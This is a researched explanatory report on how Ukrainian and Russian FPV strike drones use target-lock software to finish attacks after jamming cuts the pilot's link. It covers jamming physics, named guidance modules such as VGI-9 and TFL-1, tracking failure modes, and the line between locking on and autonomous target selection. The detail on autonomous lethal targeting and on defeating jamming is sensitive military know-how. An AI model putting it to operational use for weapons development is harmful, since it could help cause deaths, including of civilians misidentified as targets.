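# Terminal autonomy in Ukrainian attack drones when jamming cuts the operator link

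## How strike drones are flown and how jamming cuts the link

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small drone whose pilot steers by watching live video from a camera in its nose. Most have four propellers and cost about $500. Hobbyists developed FPV drones for racing and aerobatics, but since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have made them into guided weapons that carry an explosive charge into the target. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, counts more than 500 Ukrainian companies that together made 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month that year.

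Radio carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. An enemy can jam both signals by transmitting radio noise, and near valuable targets this often breaks the link just before impact. Both sides have responded with terminal autonomy, in which the drone flies the final approach without operator input, though a pilot usually still flies the rest of the route manually. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones that Ukrainian pilots fly by hand, with neural networks steering only the last part. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine were both using AI-powered drones by late October.

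### One attack, from request to impact

An FPV attack normally begins when a reconnaissance drone finds a target. The drone's crew sends the coordinates to a commander, who decides whether to strike with artillery or a drone (Reuters, March 2024). The FPV pilot therefore usually sets off towards a target that other people have already found.

Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas, describes short flights under poor conditions in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. The pilot wears goggles that show only the view from the drone's camera. To save money, the drones were built without a compass, satellite navigation receiver or any other navigational aid. The pilot found the way by knowing the ground and listening to a navigator, who could usually watch the same video alongside pictures from the reconnaissance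 drones. On a good day, about 15 minutes passed between the request and the strike.

In the BBC's *Ukraine thrown into war's bleak future as drones open new battlefront*, a reporter sat beside a Ukrainian pilot during such a flight. The pilot flew the drone over fields and woodland to a building where the team believed a Russian soldier was hiding. "He knows every puddle, every tree in the area," a colleague said of the pilot. The drone flew through an open window and exploded, and the screen turned to static.

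Throughout the flight, the drone sends video to the pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. These two signals make up the operator link, and they generally use different frequencies. According to Reuters, the pilot loses either control or the picture, depending on which frequency the enemy disrupts.

When jamming cuts the video, the pilot's goggles fill with what Ukrainian technicians call "snow", and the pilot can still send commands but has nothing to steer by. A pilot who loses the command signal instead may still see a clear picture from a drone that no longer responds. In either case the pilot can't wait for the connection to return, because a drone of this type cannot really hover, slow down or circle. It crashes or continues roughly the way it was already going. Jajcay saw both. Some drones fell out of the sky when jammers came on. On other flights the pilot, expecting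 to lose the signal near the ground, pointed the drone at the target beforehand and relied on inertia to carry it there. That might be enough to hit something large, but strikes on a doorway or basement entrance became much less precise.

Losing the video also makes it hard to tell whether a strike succeeded, as the BBC's account of the window strike illustrates. The screen goes to static both when the drone explodes and when the video fails a few seconds earlier, so the pilot needs a second drone overhead to tell a hit from a miss.

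### Two things to jam: the operator link and satellite navigation

In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025), a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, distinguishes two kinds of jamming. Jamming satellite navigation, which leaves a weapon without a reliable position, disrupts the enemy's precision strikes. Jamming control frequencies, which cuts a weapon off from its pilot, protects troops while they move.

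Losing satellite navigation hardly matters for a short-range FPV drone. In *Eyewitness to war*, an account of a visit to a Ukrainian military drone workshop in January 2026, Schwennesen found that crews took the loss of satellite signals for granted and that short-range FPV drones often carried no satellite receiver. Pilots navigated by landmarks.

Long-range attack drones fly preloaded routes of hundreds of kilometres, and for most of the flight they depend much more on knowing their position than on a link to a pilot. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers. It reports that Ukrainian long-range drones have to cross a 60 km wide strip of electronic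 warfare systems along the border, and that some do so by comparing what their cameras record with stored satellite and terrain data. Russia's Geran attack drones now also use stored map imagery, which makes them less dependent on signals that Ukraine can jam, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*.

Matching images in this way can let a drone's computer work out where the drone is. It doesn't restore the video or the commands, so it doesn't help an FPV pilot whose goggles show only static.

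The engineers Schwennesen met said their control links had stood up well to Russian interference, and they considered video the weak point of the operator link. They thought the Russians were jamming to cut off the pilot's view and had little interest in taking over the drone.

### Small jammers, large jammers and friendly ones

Jammers vary widely in range. CSIS describes portable equipment that protects a high-value vehicle or position with a "bubble" of noise roughly 200 to 300 m in radius. A drone can fly for kilometres without interference before it meets this noise near the target. Other systems run on large generators and disrupt signals across a much wider area, so a pilot may lose the drone long before the target comes into view. A May 2023 RUSI report, as summarised by Forces News, estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front. Watling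 found that by 2025 both armies had largely moved from big dedicated vehicles to scattered antennas and power units, which crews can repair quickly and run from a generator, a vehicle or the grid.

Jamming coverage along the front is patchy. The frequencies that drones use have spread faster than the equipment to jam them, and Molloy's interviewees described persistent gaps. Jammers also need electricity and people, and both run short. An instructor with the Ukrainian National Guard's "Typhoon" drone unit told C4ISRNET (*Of fiber optics and FPVs*, 2025) that each side tends to switch on its jammers only after working out who is flying. A good pilot may therefore hit the target with the first drone, but a pilot who misses has to fly the second through jamming. This makes the loss of the link likely but hard to predict for anyone planning an attack.

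Jajcay's figures for his own team show that enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of its sorties. His own side's jammers, switched on without warning, accounted for about 3 percent, and stray signals from other drones for at least another 3 percent. The 31 percent figure comes from one team in one hard-fought sector and could be too high or too low as a general guide. Commanders sometimes ordered flights into areas where they were almost certain jammers were running, which raised the losses. But the count leaves out every mission the team turned down because of interference, and those are also failures of the link.

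The small share attributed to friendly forces does not include the time crews spent waiting to fly. When Ukrainian units did announce their jamming in advance, Jajcay's drones stayed on the ground, sometimes for hours. Infantry with portable jammers switched them on whenever they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. Up to a dozen teams might be competing for a few frequencies, and a crew could wait half an hour for a free one. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, also told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones. According to Watling, units often have to coordinate their jamming down to the platoon, because the jammers on a few armoured vehicles can cut off those vehicles' own radios.

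### Losing the link with no jammer present

The radio links that FPV drones use need a mostly clear line between the two antennas. Hills, buildings and woods can block that line, as does the curve of the earth beyond the radio horizon. Even without jamming, a drone high above the fields may have a good connection with a pilot 10 km away and then lose it by descending fifty metres behind a ridge.

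Jajcay's team constantly had drones lose the signal as they neared the ground, and could not reach some targets just because they were on the wrong side of a tall building or a hill. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine’s FPV Drones*, published in March 2024, noted that FPV drones' video often turns patchy or cuts out entirely just before impact. It described local jamming and low flight among obstacles as equally good reasons to automate the last moments of an attack. A relay aircraft overhead can restore the line of sight, but CSIS found that these were not always available or reliable.

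The effects of jamming are hard to count because a drone can also lose its link when it drops below the radio horizon. A pilot whose screen goes blank at treetop height may not know whether an enemy jammer or a row of houses cut the signal.

### Why the link fails when steering matters most

During the final approach, the drone is farthest from its pilot, at its lowest altitude, and closest to any jammer protecting the target. All three weaken the link at the same time.

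Jamming gets stronger relative to the pilot's signal as the drone nears a jammer beside its target, because in open air the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it has travelled. Suppose the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful. When the drone is 5 km from each, the commands and the noise reach its antenna at equal strength. When it is 10 km from the pilot and 200 m from the jammer, the jammer is 50 times closer, and the noise arrives 2,500 times stronger than the commands. Real links tolerate a good deal of noise and real jammers vary, so this calculation can't predict where a given drone will lose contact. It does explain how a jammer small enough for infantry to carry can defeat a pilot with a good transmitter.

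At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone crosses a jamming bubble of 200 to 300 m in about seven to eleven seconds. Earlier in the flight, a pilot has time to notice and correct any drift off course. In those last seconds, a gust of wind or a turn by the truck can make the drone miss, and a pilot without a link cannot correct its course.

This is why automating only the last few hundred metres appeals to armies that are content to have a human fly the rest. If the pilot can pick out the target from outside the jammer's range, and target lock (software that keeps the chosen object in view and steers the drone to it) can manage the remaining distance, jamming can interrupt much less of the attack.

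### The other reasons to automate

Even when the link holds, the picture takes time to reach the pilot and the command takes time to travel back. Estimates of this delay vary widely. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the stresses on FPV operators, whereas Schwennesen writes that the difference between 20 and 100 milliseconds can decide whether a front-line attack succeeds. At 100 km/h, a drone covers between 55 and 85 m in two to three seconds, and less than 3 m in 100 milliseconds. A pilot could not steer through an open window with a picture that lags by 55 m. The larger figure fits a relayed or heavily processed connection much better than the direct analogue video that most front-line pilots use, and Watling also says that FPV pilots must have extremely low delay. Software on the drone can correct the course without waiting for a signal to make the round trip, so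 the argument for automation holds at either figure, though it is far stronger at the higher one.

Delay matters most when the target is moving, and how much it matters depends on the direction of approach, according to CSIS. A drone chasing a vehicle from behind closes the gap slowly, which gives the pilot time to react, but in a head-on approach the two speeds add up. If the drone flies at 100 km/h and a truck drives at 50 km/h, the drone closes the last 250 m in 18 seconds from behind and six seconds head-on. A truck crossing the drone's path is harder still to hit, because the pilot has to keep realigning the drone as the target moves away from the middle of the picture.

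The instructor in the C4ISRNET interview described a shortage of pilots and an even greater shortage of motivated ones. He said it takes at least three months to bring a complete newcomer up to beginner level. By contrast, soldiers can learn to use drones with automated functions in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS. The instructor put the success rate of the best pilots at 70 to 80 percent and that of some new ones at 20 percent. These are one man's estimates, but the wide gap suggests that a hand-flown attack depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Russian forces also hunt for the pilots and have pushed them further back from the front, which lengthens the radio link.

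A pilot who steers by hand can fly only one drone at a time, and Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, so developers want a single operator to handle several drones at once. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for FPV drones, told CSIS it hoped pilots would eventually only have to launch a drone and mark a point on the map. As of early 2025, this was still mainly a reason to invest in autonomy rather than the way units fought. CSIS found that swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, had not gone beyond small experiments.

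Jamming appears to be the strongest of these pressures, and pilots tend to name it first. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Reuters report by Pavlov and Hunder (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said of a strike at a range of 20 km on what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." In August 2026, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment similarly described growing use of drones that can finish a mission after Russian jamming has cut the operator link, in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

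Pilots' choices when nobody is jamming them are better evidence. A commander told Watling in August 2025 that his pilots "would never use pixel lock" (a common name for target lock) while they had video, except against a few kinds of target, because it made them much less effective. If delay or moving targets were the main problem, those pilots would want the software on a clear link too. But they belonged to an experienced unit and needed the help least, and a soldier with a month's training might choose differently. The National Guard's purchases also suggest that jamming is the main problem. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that no jammer can affect, now make up 70 percent of the drones the Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable doesn't help an unskilled pilot, and Jajcay had heard that it makes the drone harder to fly.

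## What target lock does after the operator chooses

To use target lock, the pilot marks an object on the live video. Software then follows the object from frame to frame, while a second process steers the drone towards it. Both run on a small onboard computer and use the drone's own camera, so they keep working when jamming cuts the operator link.

### From the mark to the dive

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of Underdog, a target-lock module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other firms' drones. Janusz, a test pilot, flew an unarmed FPV drone about 60 m up and found a black SUV driving along fields in western Ukraine. He placed a square cursor over the vehicle, and a steadied close-up appeared in the corner of his screen. When he selected "pixel lock", the screen displayed "ENGAGE" and cross-hairs settled on the middle of the SUV.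 Janusz lifted his hands from the controller, and the drone dived. It had almost reached the windscreen when he resumed manual control and turned it away. The driver manoeuvred for the next half-hour but never escaped the drone.

The conditions were easy, as the newspaper points out. It was daylight, the SUV was slow, no branches or power lines got in the way, and there was no other traffic for the software to confuse it with. When Janusz turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, the cursor briefly showed that he could lock onto it too. This kind of lock does not check whether the marked object is an enemy vehicle, a decoy or the pilot's own van.

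A frontline video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone shows the same sequence under jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes it second by second. The drone loses its signal several times early on. At 56 seconds, a message indicates that the system is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies to the locked point without further input. If the link had failed permanently before the pilot marked a target, the lock would have had nothing to follow.

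Two people sometimes share the decision. *Killer Robots Are About to Fill Ukrainian Skies* (Marson and Michaels, 2024) describes a navigator who tapped a Russian ammunition truck on a tablet and a pilot who then flicked a switch to start the attack. In a strike that The New York Times followed, a pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, were looking for a Russian drone team in some abandoned warehouses, where jammers had already stopped two hand-flown drones. Bober checked the video against a digital map and agreed that they had the right building, and Lipa released the drone. It lost its signal on the way down but still hit an outside wall. It remained unclear whether anyone was inside the building.

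### What the software stores, and how it steers

In the simplest version, the software stores a patch of the image around the pilot's mark and searches each new frame for the region that most resembles it. This works without any information about what the object is. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the technique to the focus tracking that good digital cameras have had for years.

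A patch goes out of date quickly during an attack because the target grows in the picture as the drone approaches. A truck looks ten times wider at 50 m than at 500 m and covers a hundred times the area. The patch may also include some of the road or field behind the truck. Some systems therefore also estimate the target's boundary, which helps to separate the truck from its background and keep the aim on it as it grows.

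Software can also store an object class, such as "car" or "tank", learned from many labelled pictures. Mex, the Ukrainian pilot whose 20 km strike was described earlier, told Pavlov and Hunder that his guidance system had a trained "memory bank" of motorcycles, cars and other objects. He said he could set a point while still two or three kilometres from a car and the system would adjust to the car. This helps a pilot working with a small, shaky picture. It also gives the software some influence over exactly what the drone hits, which matters more when several cars are close together.

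The second process steers mainly by the object's position in the picture. If the truck drifts left, the drone turns left, then measures the truck's position in the next frame and corrects again. This loop runs entirely on board and repeats many times a second.

Keeping the target in view can be easier than flying to it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, has said that detection and tracking are not the hardest part, and that control gets harder as speeds rise. He was talking about drones that intercept other aircraft, but makers of attack drones have met a similar problem. Vyriy Drone, a Ukrainian manufacturer, found an autopilot harder to develop for drones with rotors than for winged ones, according to Militarnyi's *Drones with "machine vision" are being mass-produced in Ukraine*. In Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, a Ukrainian soldier with the call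 sign Bison says that a gust near the ground can carry a locked drone off course, and that the software cannot decide to make a second pass. The drone may then miss even with a good lock.

### Which functions use machine learning

Manufacturers and journalists use "AI drone" for at least four different functions. These functions are easy to confuse because one module may contain several.

In the most basic form, an autopilot keeps the drone at the same height, speed and heading through interference until the link returns or the drone hits something. This needs no machine learning and no target, but the drone will miss a vehicle that drives away. When videos of supposedly automated Ukrainian strikes appeared in March 2024, The War Zone (TWZ) noted that such an autopilot might account for them, because the tank and the car in the videos were both stationary.

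Target lock in the strict sense means following a marked object, and it may or may not involve machine learning. razomua.media's *Drone Without a Pilot* describes a Dutch start-up's interceptor that tracks other drones with computer vision and a guidance algorithm but no AI model. Its developer left the model out so that nobody would have to retrain the system when an enemy drone changed shape. Nazar Bigun, NORDA's chief executive, likewise told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that "autonomous control systems" describes his products better than conventional artificial intelligence does, though they may include a trained model for recognising military equipment. But the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists target locking among the tasks that machine learning performs. Both descriptions can be right, since companies build the function in different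 ways.

Machine learning can refine the aim after the pilot has chosen a target. A trained network estimates the target's edges or keeps tracking it when the light changes. The Fourth Law has put much of its effort into this approach. Azhnyuk told The Kyiv Independent that his software could recognise a target as it passed through shadow or a line of trees, where a lock on a fixed set of pixels would fail.

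Target recognition, which classifies what the camera picks up, also depends on machine learning. Drones that pick their own targets would need it, because without a pilot's mark they have to start from some description of what to look for. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told The Kyiv Independent that the software could distinguish a tank from a person, but that nobody had solved the problem of distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She partly blamed the training footage, most of which came from cheap analogue cameras. She also suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

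Such claims are hard to check from published footage. In late 2023, videos from Russia's Lancet attack drones often included a box around the target and the words "target locked". Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* explains that such a box requires some form of object-recognition software, but the software might only be highlighting the target for a person who was still steering. By mid-February 2024, the boxes had disappeared from new videos. Several experts thought Russia had probably withdrawn the feature because it wasn't ready, but they couldn't confirm this.

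### VGI-9: small corrections while the link lasts

Drone manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 was one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. It combines course-holding with a target lock. The pilot enters a code before each mission so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting functions. The pilot then flies the drone by hand, with an enlarged view of part of the scene in one corner of the screen. The screen also shows how badly interference is affecting the connection.

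If the drone runs into jamming on the way, the pilot can switch on the course-holding mode, which CSIS compares to a car's cruise control. The drone may then fly clear of the jamming, returning control to the pilot. Near the target, the pilot confirms the object visually and activates the lock, and the drone starts its final descent.

After target lock, the pilot can still adjust the drone's path with the control stick while the link lasts, for example to hit one part of a tank instead of another. When the link goes, the software finishes the attack with the aim it has. CSIS found that this aim was good enough for large targets such as tanks and artillery but did not guarantee a hit on a particular part of a vehicle. Euromaidan Press reports the same limitation in the system from the intercepted video. CSIS also states that VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h, but it describes no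 test behind the figure.

CSIS mentions only adjustments to the path on VGI-9, whereas Janusz could take back full control of his Underdog drone just short of the windscreen. Adjusting the path and taking back control both need a working link, so the time a pilot has for either depends on the distance at which the link fails.

### TFL-1: a cheap module with several modes

TFL-1 is The Fourth Law's guidance module. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in a magnified part of the video and flipped one switch. A red square closed around the truck and the software took control. One algorithm followed the truck and another flew the drone, while a separate neural network kept refining the truck's boundaries.

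Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which draws on a report in Le Monde, lists three colour-coded modes: green for manual tracking, red for AI targeting, and blue for an enhanced neural-network mode against armoured vehicles. The demonstration for CSIS paired a red square with a neural network, so the colours don't neatly separate the functions that use machine learning from those that don't.

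The company claims that the module takes control for the final 500 m. DroneXL (2026) compares this with The New York Times' estimate of roughly 400 yards, or about 365 m. A soldier who took part in a trial told Le Monde that the module could track a moving target from 400 m. These figures are reasonably close. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the company advertises a higher figure of 500 to 1,000 m without communication for its own Lupynis-10 drone, which carries the module.

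Most accounts put the module's price between $50 and $100. The Fourth Law's own estimate, that the module adds 10 to 20 percent to a drone's cost, fits the prices Ukrainian forces pay better than Velhan's claim that it costs less than a tenth as much as a typical FPV drone. Velhan's claim would require a drone that costs well over $500. Vyriy sells a complete drone with TFL-1 for $448, according to UNITED24 Media, and the Lupynis-10 costs about $480.

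Like VGI-9, TFL-1 has a cruise mode, so its response to a lost link depends on whether the pilot has already locked on to a target. If jamming cuts the link before the lock, the drone can continue along its path until control returns. If the link fails after the lock, the drone attacks.

A module from another Ukrainian manufacturer, TAF Drones, instead takes control "when communication is lost", according to a company announcement that Kyiv Post reported in June. If so, jamming can start the final approach without the pilot flipping a switch at that moment. TAF claims that the module can track a stationary target from 500 m but a moving one from only 150 m. Single range figures for other products may hide a similar difference. The company also advertises an ability to abort in mid-flight, but if the pilot has to send the abort order, it must travel over the link that the enemy is jamming.

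Some of the sales language promises more than a lock can deliver. *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*, about another manufacturer's drone fitted with the TFL-1 module, says the module "guarantees a precise strike" even after a complete loss of communication. But an engineer with a Ukrainian brigade that bought 100 of the modules told Le Monde that reliable AI guidance was extremely difficult to achieve, especially for recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

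### How a lock fails

Software that follows an object on video commonly fails when something hides the object, its appearance changes, it blends into the background, or a similar object passes close by. *Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking* (2026), which presents a test collection for tracking software, includes all four among 19 conditions that make tracking difficult, along with poor light, fog, blur and low resolution.

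Much of the detailed evidence comes from general research on tracking, which shows how failures happen but can't supply a failure rate for attack drones. Researchers often test on long, deliberately difficult videos, while a drone's lock may have to last only a few seconds. But the drone's computer must be light, and cheap enough to destroy in the attack, while researchers can use computers without those limits.

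*Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) describes a widely used tracker that followed a bus until something hid it completely, then failed to find it when it reappeared. The tracker had updated its stored picture of the bus too often while the bus was hidden, so the picture no longer matched. The paper's modified tracker, which was more selective about what it stored, kept track of the bus. If a target lock never updates its stored picture, the target will soon look too different to match, but if it updates while something blocks the view, it replaces the picture of the target with one of the obstruction.

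A sharp change of viewpoint causes similar trouble. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026) tested software that tracks many objects at once in video from a fast-moving drone. The software did worst at an overpass and a campus entrance, where objects were small and often hidden and the camera moved in complicated ways, and better where traffic was sparse. According to the paper, keeping track of which object is which during such violent camera movement is an unsolved problem. A diving FPV drone moves its camera in the same way, though a lock has to track only one object.

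A simple lock stores a patch of the current video and doesn't compare it with a model of a tank or an aircraft, so unusual paint makes no difference to it, though a sudden shadow might. Software trained to recognise classes of target may cope better with the shadow but worse with the paint. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that Russian forces repainted aircraft and placed tyres on them after a Ukrainian drone attack on their air bases. She thought this might confuse a drone whose software compared the aircraft with stored images.

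A distant target covers little of the picture, and a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when the target is only a few pixels across. Vyriy's staff said that people and computers both struggle to find a green tank in a green field, partly because FPV cameras are poor. The company sometimes got round this with a thermal camera, which shows the tank as a white spot on black.

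Claims about lock range vary widely. NORDA says that its lock worked from 400 m in early versions and from 2,000 m by the summer of 2025. But in May 2025 another Ukrainian manufacturer, who had been testing such drones for almost two years, called the technology "raw" and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The two companies may have been using different cameras and software. One may also have been describing locking onto a target the pilot had marked, and the other recognising a target by software. A pilot can mark a dark speck on a road before any software could classify it as a truck. At very long lock ranges, the pilot may not be able to identify the target either.

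### Losing the target and following the wrong one

When a target disappears behind a building, the software may be able to detect the problem. Tracking software commonly calculates how closely the best match in each new frame resembles the stored target. If the match becomes very poor, the designer can have the drone respond in some other way, such as holding its course, searching again or handing back control if the link still works, though handing back control is little use when the pilot has no picture. CSIS's account of VGI-9 explains what happens when the operator link fails but not what happens when the lock fails, which is just as important for assessing the weapon.

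Following the wrong object is harder to detect, because the match can remain good throughout. In one of the videos in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, the standard tracker switched from its target to a similar fish that swam in front of it. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026), on software for following one drone from another, found that look-alikes and background patterns could produce responses comparable to those from the true target, sometimes resulting in an "incorrect but visually plausible" position. Nothing in such a match would trigger an alarm, so a drone that switched trucks this way would keep steering towards the wrong one.

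A pilot with working video might see the cross-hairs slide from one vehicle to another and intervene. After the link fails, no one can correct the error before impact, although the crew of a reconnaissance drone overhead may see it happen. The drone could then hit an ambulance even though the pilot's original choice, a military truck, was sound.

The best-known possible case from the war of a lock jumping to the wrong object involves a Lancet. Footage published in January 2024 showed the drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The cause could also have been a steering fault or an operator's mistake, since Lancet videos don't show whether a person or the software was flying. The footage supports the view that such errors happen in combat, but it is little help in estimating how often.

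### What is new compared with older missiles

Guided missiles have worked in much the same way for half a century. The US Air Force accepted its first AGM-65 Maverick, an air-launched missile for use against tanks and other ground targets, in August 1972. According to *Raytheon (Hughes) AGM-65 Maverick*, a camera in the missile's nose sends a picture to a cockpit screen, the pilot selects a target, and the missile locks on to that image before launch. The missile then homes on the target by itself. The U.S. Air Force's *AGM-65 Maverick* calls this "launch-and-leave", because the pilot can turn away at once or attack something else. A later version magnified the picture so the pilot could lock on to smaller and more distant targets, much as an FPV pilot can with the zoomed window.

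In one respect, an FPV drone leaves more to its pilot than a Maverick missile does. A Maverick pilot chooses the target before launch, from up to 13 nautical miles (24 km) away. An FPV pilot usually chooses while the drone is in flight, from a kilometre away or less, and can still change course afterwards if the link holds. Someone who accepts the Maverick can reasonably ask why a lock that covers the last 500 m is troubling.

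Lorenz Meier, whose company Auterion supplies guidance computers for Ukrainian drones, told Marson and Michaels, "None of this is new. The difference is the price." The Air Force's fact sheet lists the Maverick at $17,000 to $110,000, depending on the version. Even the cheapest costs about 38 times as much as Vyriy's drone with TFL-1. Price alone overstates the drone's advantage, since it carries only a few kilograms of explosive and the lightest Maverick warhead weighs 57 kg. The smaller charge may still be enough for a parked truck.

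Target-lock modules are cheap enough to be used in very large numbers. The Air Force bought 25,750 of the first two Maverick versions. NORDA, one of several Ukrainian suppliers, had delivered more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025, according to The New York Times. At that scale, an error too rare to matter much among a few thousand missiles could happen regularly. The users are also now infantry soldiers, who may have had a day's training on the system, instead of aircrew.

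The savings come partly from using a cheap camera, which makes the failures described above more likely, and partly from using a cheap video link. Oleksiy Babenko, Vyriy's founder, told Marson and Michaels that his company used a computer and a camera costing about $15 each. Russian jamming was cutting the analogue video that pilots needed to reach the target area. Vyriy was working on a more resistant connection, but Babenko wanted to keep the cost under $50 and said, "We can't put some high price video link." At that price, a manufacturer can more easily afford software that can finish an attack alone than a radio that would let the pilot stop it.

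## Where locking on ends and choosing a target begins

With a target lock, the drone follows what the pilot has marked, so the pilot usually chooses what it attacks. Some newer drones can attack with much less instruction, such as an approximate location, or a type of vehicle and a stretch of road. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian drones with no radio link picked their own aim points over the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, when one of them killed three people.

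Target selection means deciding which object a weapon will attack. It differs from target recognition, which only classifies what the camera sees. Software can recognise ten trucks in a convoy, draw a box around each and leave the pilot to pick one. It can also select a target without recognising anything, for instance by steering towards whatever moves.

One way to tell whether the operator or the software selected the target is to imagine two identical trucks parked side by side where the drone arrives. If the operator's actions determine which truck the drone hits, the operator selected the target. If the drone hits whichever truck the software finds to be the stronger match, the software selected it, even though a person chose the place, the time and the type of vehicle.

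Calling a drone "autonomous" doesn't settle whether it chooses its own target. CSIS uses the word for systems that can decide how to achieve a goal, and "automated" for those that only carry out a programmed procedure. By that definition, a drone that found its own way around a building to a truck the pilot had marked might be autonomous, even though the pilot chose the target. A landmine has no computer, yet nobody chooses which vehicle sets it off.

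### From one marked object to an open search

Operators can hand over the choice of target by degrees.

| What the operator does | What the human has decided | What the software settles |
|---|---|---|
| Marks one object on the video | Which object to attack, and when | How to follow and reach it, and often which part to hit |
| Marks a spot | Roughly where to strike, usually with one object in mind | Which object near the spot to attack |
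| Names a class and an area | The type of target and where to look for it | Whether anything there belongs to the class, and which one to attack |
| Sends the drone to search | To launch this drone in this direction | What to attack, where and when, within the limits of its training and battery |

When The Fourth Law demonstrated its TFL-1 module on a moving truck, the pilot saw the truck and chose it as the target. The lock could still have jumped to a similar truck on the way, and the drone would then have hit that one instead. This would have been a malfunction, because nobody had designed the drone to choose between trucks.

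Marking a spot gives the software more discretion over the target. A pilot's cursor rarely lands exactly on a distant vehicle, and software that shifts the mark a few metres to fit the vehicle's outline only refines the pilot's choice. On a busy road, the same correction could move the mark to a different vehicle.

When the operator gives the drone a class of target and an area to search, the operator may never see the object it attacks. A commander who orders an attack on fuel tankers on a certain road is predicting that every vehicle there that looks like a fuel tanker will be a legitimate target. The commander may have good grounds for that prediction, but has to make it before the vehicle appears.

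People also set some of the limits on an open search. Programmers chose which classes of object the software learned to recognize, and the battery restricts how far the drone can fly. But these limits come from the drone's design, and whoever launches it hasn't adjusted them for the particular attack.

How much of the target choice is left to the software also depends on what is at the scene, so it may vary even when the same drone is used in the same way. Telling the drone to attack a tank in a field that contains only one comes close to marking that tank, whereas marking a spot in a car park full of similar vans leaves most of the choice to the software.

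Until recently, nearly all the drones in this war needed a person to find the target. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (August 2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reported that machine vision had so far been used on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had chosen. In a few cases the drone may have chosen the target itself, but the evidence that an attack took place is usually much better than the evidence about who or what picked the target.

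### A point set two or three kilometres from a car

In November 2025, Mex, the Ukrainian pilot whose guidance system had a "memory bank" of vehicles, told Pavlov and Hunder that if he set a "pinpoint 2-3 kilometres away from the car during approach", the system would adjust to the car. This example falls somewhere between marking an object and naming a class.

He most likely meant that the drone was two or three kilometres from the car when he placed the point on or near it. At 2.5 km, a car 4.5 m long spans about a tenth of a degree, or about one pixel on an assumed camera with a 90-degree view and a picture 1,000 pixels wide. Magnification would help the pilot a little, but the software would have almost nothing to compare with its memory bank at that distance. The adjustment would have to come later, when the car looked larger in the picture, and by then jamming might have cut the operator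 link.

At 100 km/h, the drone would need 72 to 108 seconds to cover the distance. A car driving at 50 km/h would travel 1 to 1.5 km in that time. If the software followed the original speck all the way, Mex selected the target and the memory bank only helped him hit it. If the drone flew to the point and then attacked whatever looked like a car, the software selected the target, which might not have been the car Mex saw.

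His words could also mean that the point was two or three kilometres from the car. The software would then have been searching a circle of roughly 13 to 28 square kilometres for a target defined only by class and area. This seems unlikely, because Mex spoke of "the car", as if he already had one in mind, and a search that wide would go well beyond what manufacturers were then advertising for target lock.

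Mex used the system in combat, so his account is good evidence that some pilots no longer have to mark an object exactly. But the account relies on one translated sentence about a system the article does not name, so it is weak evidence of how much the software can decide on its own.

### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched small drones from trucks inside Russia and struck bombers parked at air bases. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported Ukraine's statement that the drones used AI "to find and strike their targets when they lost signal". The drones were reportedly finishing attacks that people had planned beforehand, which would have left the software much less to do than the search that "find" suggests.

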